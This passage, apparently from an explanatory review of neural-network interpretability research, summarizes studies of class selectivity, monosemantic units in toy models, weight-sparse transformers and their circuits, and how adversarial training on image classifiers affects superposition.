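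A network could reduce the selectivity penalty by rotating its selective directions away from the unit axes. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so rotation does not explain the whole drop in unit selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was similar at every penalty strength, so some of the selectivity there may have moved off the axes rather than disappeared.

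A unit can also become less selective without changing which features it responds to. Suppose its average activation is 8 for its best class and 2 for the others, which gives a selectivity of 0.6. If a larger bias adds 10 to every activation, the averages become 18 and 12, and selectivity falls to 0.2, even though the next layer can subtract the constant. The search for the best rotation corrects for this by subtracting the lowest value on each axis before calculating selectivity. The maximum selectivity still fell, so added constants don't fully explain the drop either.

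These results don't show that monosemantic units are harmful, because a unit can be monosemantic and still have low class selectivity, like the eye detector in the earlier example. The reward for selectivity works against such units. Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers also improved ResNet-18, while penalizing it in the last three gained less than half a point. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which occur in many classes, so monosemantic units there should have low class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos did not label the features that units detected, so the penalty could have increased polysemanticity, decreased it or left it unchanged.

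### Monosemantic units at the same loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, avoided this ambiguity by using known features. Their main model receives 512 features that a fixed random matrix $P$ has squeezed into 64 dimensions, and it has to recover them:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(APx+b),\qquad x'=Bh .$$

Training adjusts $A$, $B$ and $b$. Each feature is active with probability 1/64, so about eight are active at once. The input is in superposition, but the hidden layer usually has 1,024 units, enough for each feature to have its own unit.

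Let $h_k(j)$ be the activation of unit $k$ when only feature $j$ is present, at strength 1. The measure of monosemanticity is the strongest response divided by the sum of all responses:

$$r_k=\frac{\max_j h_k(j)}{\sum_j h_k(j)} .$$

A unit with responses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three features scores 0.6. Jermyn and colleagues counted a unit as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Changing only the learning rate produced very different networks with almost the same loss. At low rates, most units responded to many features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit and five had two. The remaining four had units that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. The loss therefore does not determine how polysemantic the units are. An experiment that changes both the normalization and the learning rate also cannot show that normalization alone caused the result.

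The monosemantic units had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. A negative bias protects a unit from interference. If the feature directions in the input are random and have length 1, the other active features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2 to each feature's readout. A unit that responds only above 0.4 stays inactive about 97% of the time when its input is only this noise. In one trained model, the monosemantic units began to respond at roughly 0.4.

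Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started with biases around −1, so no unit was active and the network could not learn. Weight decay on the biases alone then moved them slowly toward zero until units began to activate and the network started learning normally. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final loss included no penalty. This procedure produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried.

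The effect on the loss depended on the width of the hidden layer:

- With 16 to 128 units, the loss was the same as without the negative start.
- With 256 to 512 units, it was slightly higher.
- With more than 512 units, and so more units than features, it was slightly lower.

At its best strength, an L1 penalty on activations gave about as many monosemantic units as starting the biases at negative values. Too strong a penalty hurt performance, and too weak a penalty left more polysemantic units. Negative initial biases also have a weakness, because fast decay can carry them past the useful range before the network has learned the features. In a harder task, which required computing the absolute value of each feature, negative initial biases also needed a high learning rate or slow decay. The more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss in this task.

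About one polysemantic unit remained per input dimension (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128). Together, these units computed an almost linear function that slightly raised the estimate of every feature in proportion to its apparent strength. There were so few of them because a linear function of the input can use at most as many independent directions as the input has dimensions.

Two monosemantic units for the same feature are not always redundant. Each ReLU unit can add one bend to the curve relating a feature's apparent strength to the network's estimate. When a feature had two such units, the network could filter out weak signals, respond steeply to intermediate ones and follow strong ones closely.

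These results require sparse features. Monosemantic units became rarer as more features were active at once, and almost none remained when the average input had twice as many active features as input dimensions.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Jermyn and colleagues hoped that sparse connections would reduce the compute needed for wide layers, but they fixed the connections at random before training, and even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead determined the connections during training.

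The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After each AdamW step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights usually shrinks over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The method also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads, computes or writes values.

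The number of nonzero weights depends on the choice of axes much more than the L2 norm does. A neuron needs one weight to read a feature from a single coordinate of the residual stream, but four if the feature is spread over four coordinates. Duplicate neurons also add nonzero weights. A limit on nonzero weights therefore discourages rotated and redundant codes. However, a wide enough layer can separate features without using more weights. A polysemantic neuron that reads two features from two coordinates and passes each to its own output coordinate has four weights, and so do two neurons that handle one feature each.

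Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, a pruning procedure learns which nodes to keep. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The procedure minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps, and it freezes all other nodes at their average activation. Circuit size is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes at a task loss of 0.15.

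At equal pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Part of this difference arises because circuit size is measured by counting weights, and sparse models have fewer weights per neuron. If ten neurons read from ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 weights between them, while a model with only four incoming weights per neuron has at most 40, whatever the neurons respond to. Smaller circuits are therefore weak evidence that neurons are more monosemantic.

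Inspecting the circuits gives more direct evidence. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and nine weights. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching quote. Some of the nodes, but not all, were monosemantic over the whole training distribution. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

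Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. SoLU, by comparison, needed almost no extra parameters. With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and lower loss. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and as of November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

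### Tests of sparse circuits and single weights

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results using tasks in ordinary English, but found evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect how the full model performs those tasks. The pruning objective rewards a low task loss rather than agreement with the full model, so it could find nodes that solve the task differently once everything else is frozen. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit's nodes severely damages performance on the task, so the nodes matter, but they may play a different role in the full model.

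Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual MLP weights without pruning the model for particular tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One such rule might be that the weight matters at words for speaking.

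They then tested each rule on new text. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75%, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true.

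| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Removing a single weight tends to have a larger effect in a sparse model, which makes the effect easier to describe, but the models ranked in the same order when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. The test also concerns weights rather than neurons, and a polysemantic neuron could have several incoming weights that each follow a simple rule.

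A model can have small circuits without sparse weights. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in a language model, without additional training. Those neurons may still respond to unrelated features in other text.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make a network fail. Adversarial training includes such changes in the objective:

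$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;\,x+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In the toy model's pentagon, an attacker who changes four of the features by 0.1 each, with the right signs, shifts the fifth feature's readout by 0.22. If the feature directions were perpendicular, the readout would not shift. If robustness depends on removing this interference, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. The hypothesis could also explain why robust networks are often less accurate on ordinary images, since with less superposition they would have room for fewer features.

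Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of small clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

| Data | Networks | Width | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One hidden layer, fully connected | 8 to 512 units | 2 to 10 |
| MNIST | One convolutional layer | 8 to 64 channels | 2 to 10 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Deeper fully connected and convolutional networks | Fixed | 2, 3 and 10 |
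| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | A quarter to twice the standard width | 10 |

They generated the attacks by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and cuts off any change larger than $\varepsilon$. They used 40 steps per batch for the two MNIST-style datasets and 10 for CIFAR-10, so training required many times more computation than usual. They compared attack strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder with four times as many directions as the layer had units, and counted effective features on both clean and attacked images.

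The prediction failed. With two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features to up to twice the baseline. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%, mainly in early layers. With three classes, the number often rose under weak attacks and fell under strong ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the results shifted toward fewer features.

Width had the opposite effect to difficulty. On MNIST, networks with only eight hidden units lost features in every task, while networks with 512 gained features even when there were ten classes. In the standard ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the deepest layers had up to four times as many as before. At a quarter of the standard width, the deepest layers no longer showed this increase.

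Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity keeps fewer features. This account fits the main trends, but they did not examine what the added features detect. Several results also remain unexplained. For example, some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. Features also disappeared mostly from the first layer in fully connected networks but from the second in convolutional ones.

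As in the dropout experiments, a higher or lower count does not necessarily mean more or less superposition, and a change in activation scale could affect the count.

The count also doesn't show whether units became more monosemantic. Earlier research found that adversarially trained networks often learn features that people recognize more easily. Bereska and colleagues point out that if having fewer features were the only reason, the count should have fallen in every network. Robust training may instead replace uninterpretable features with interpretable ones, possibly in larger numbers.
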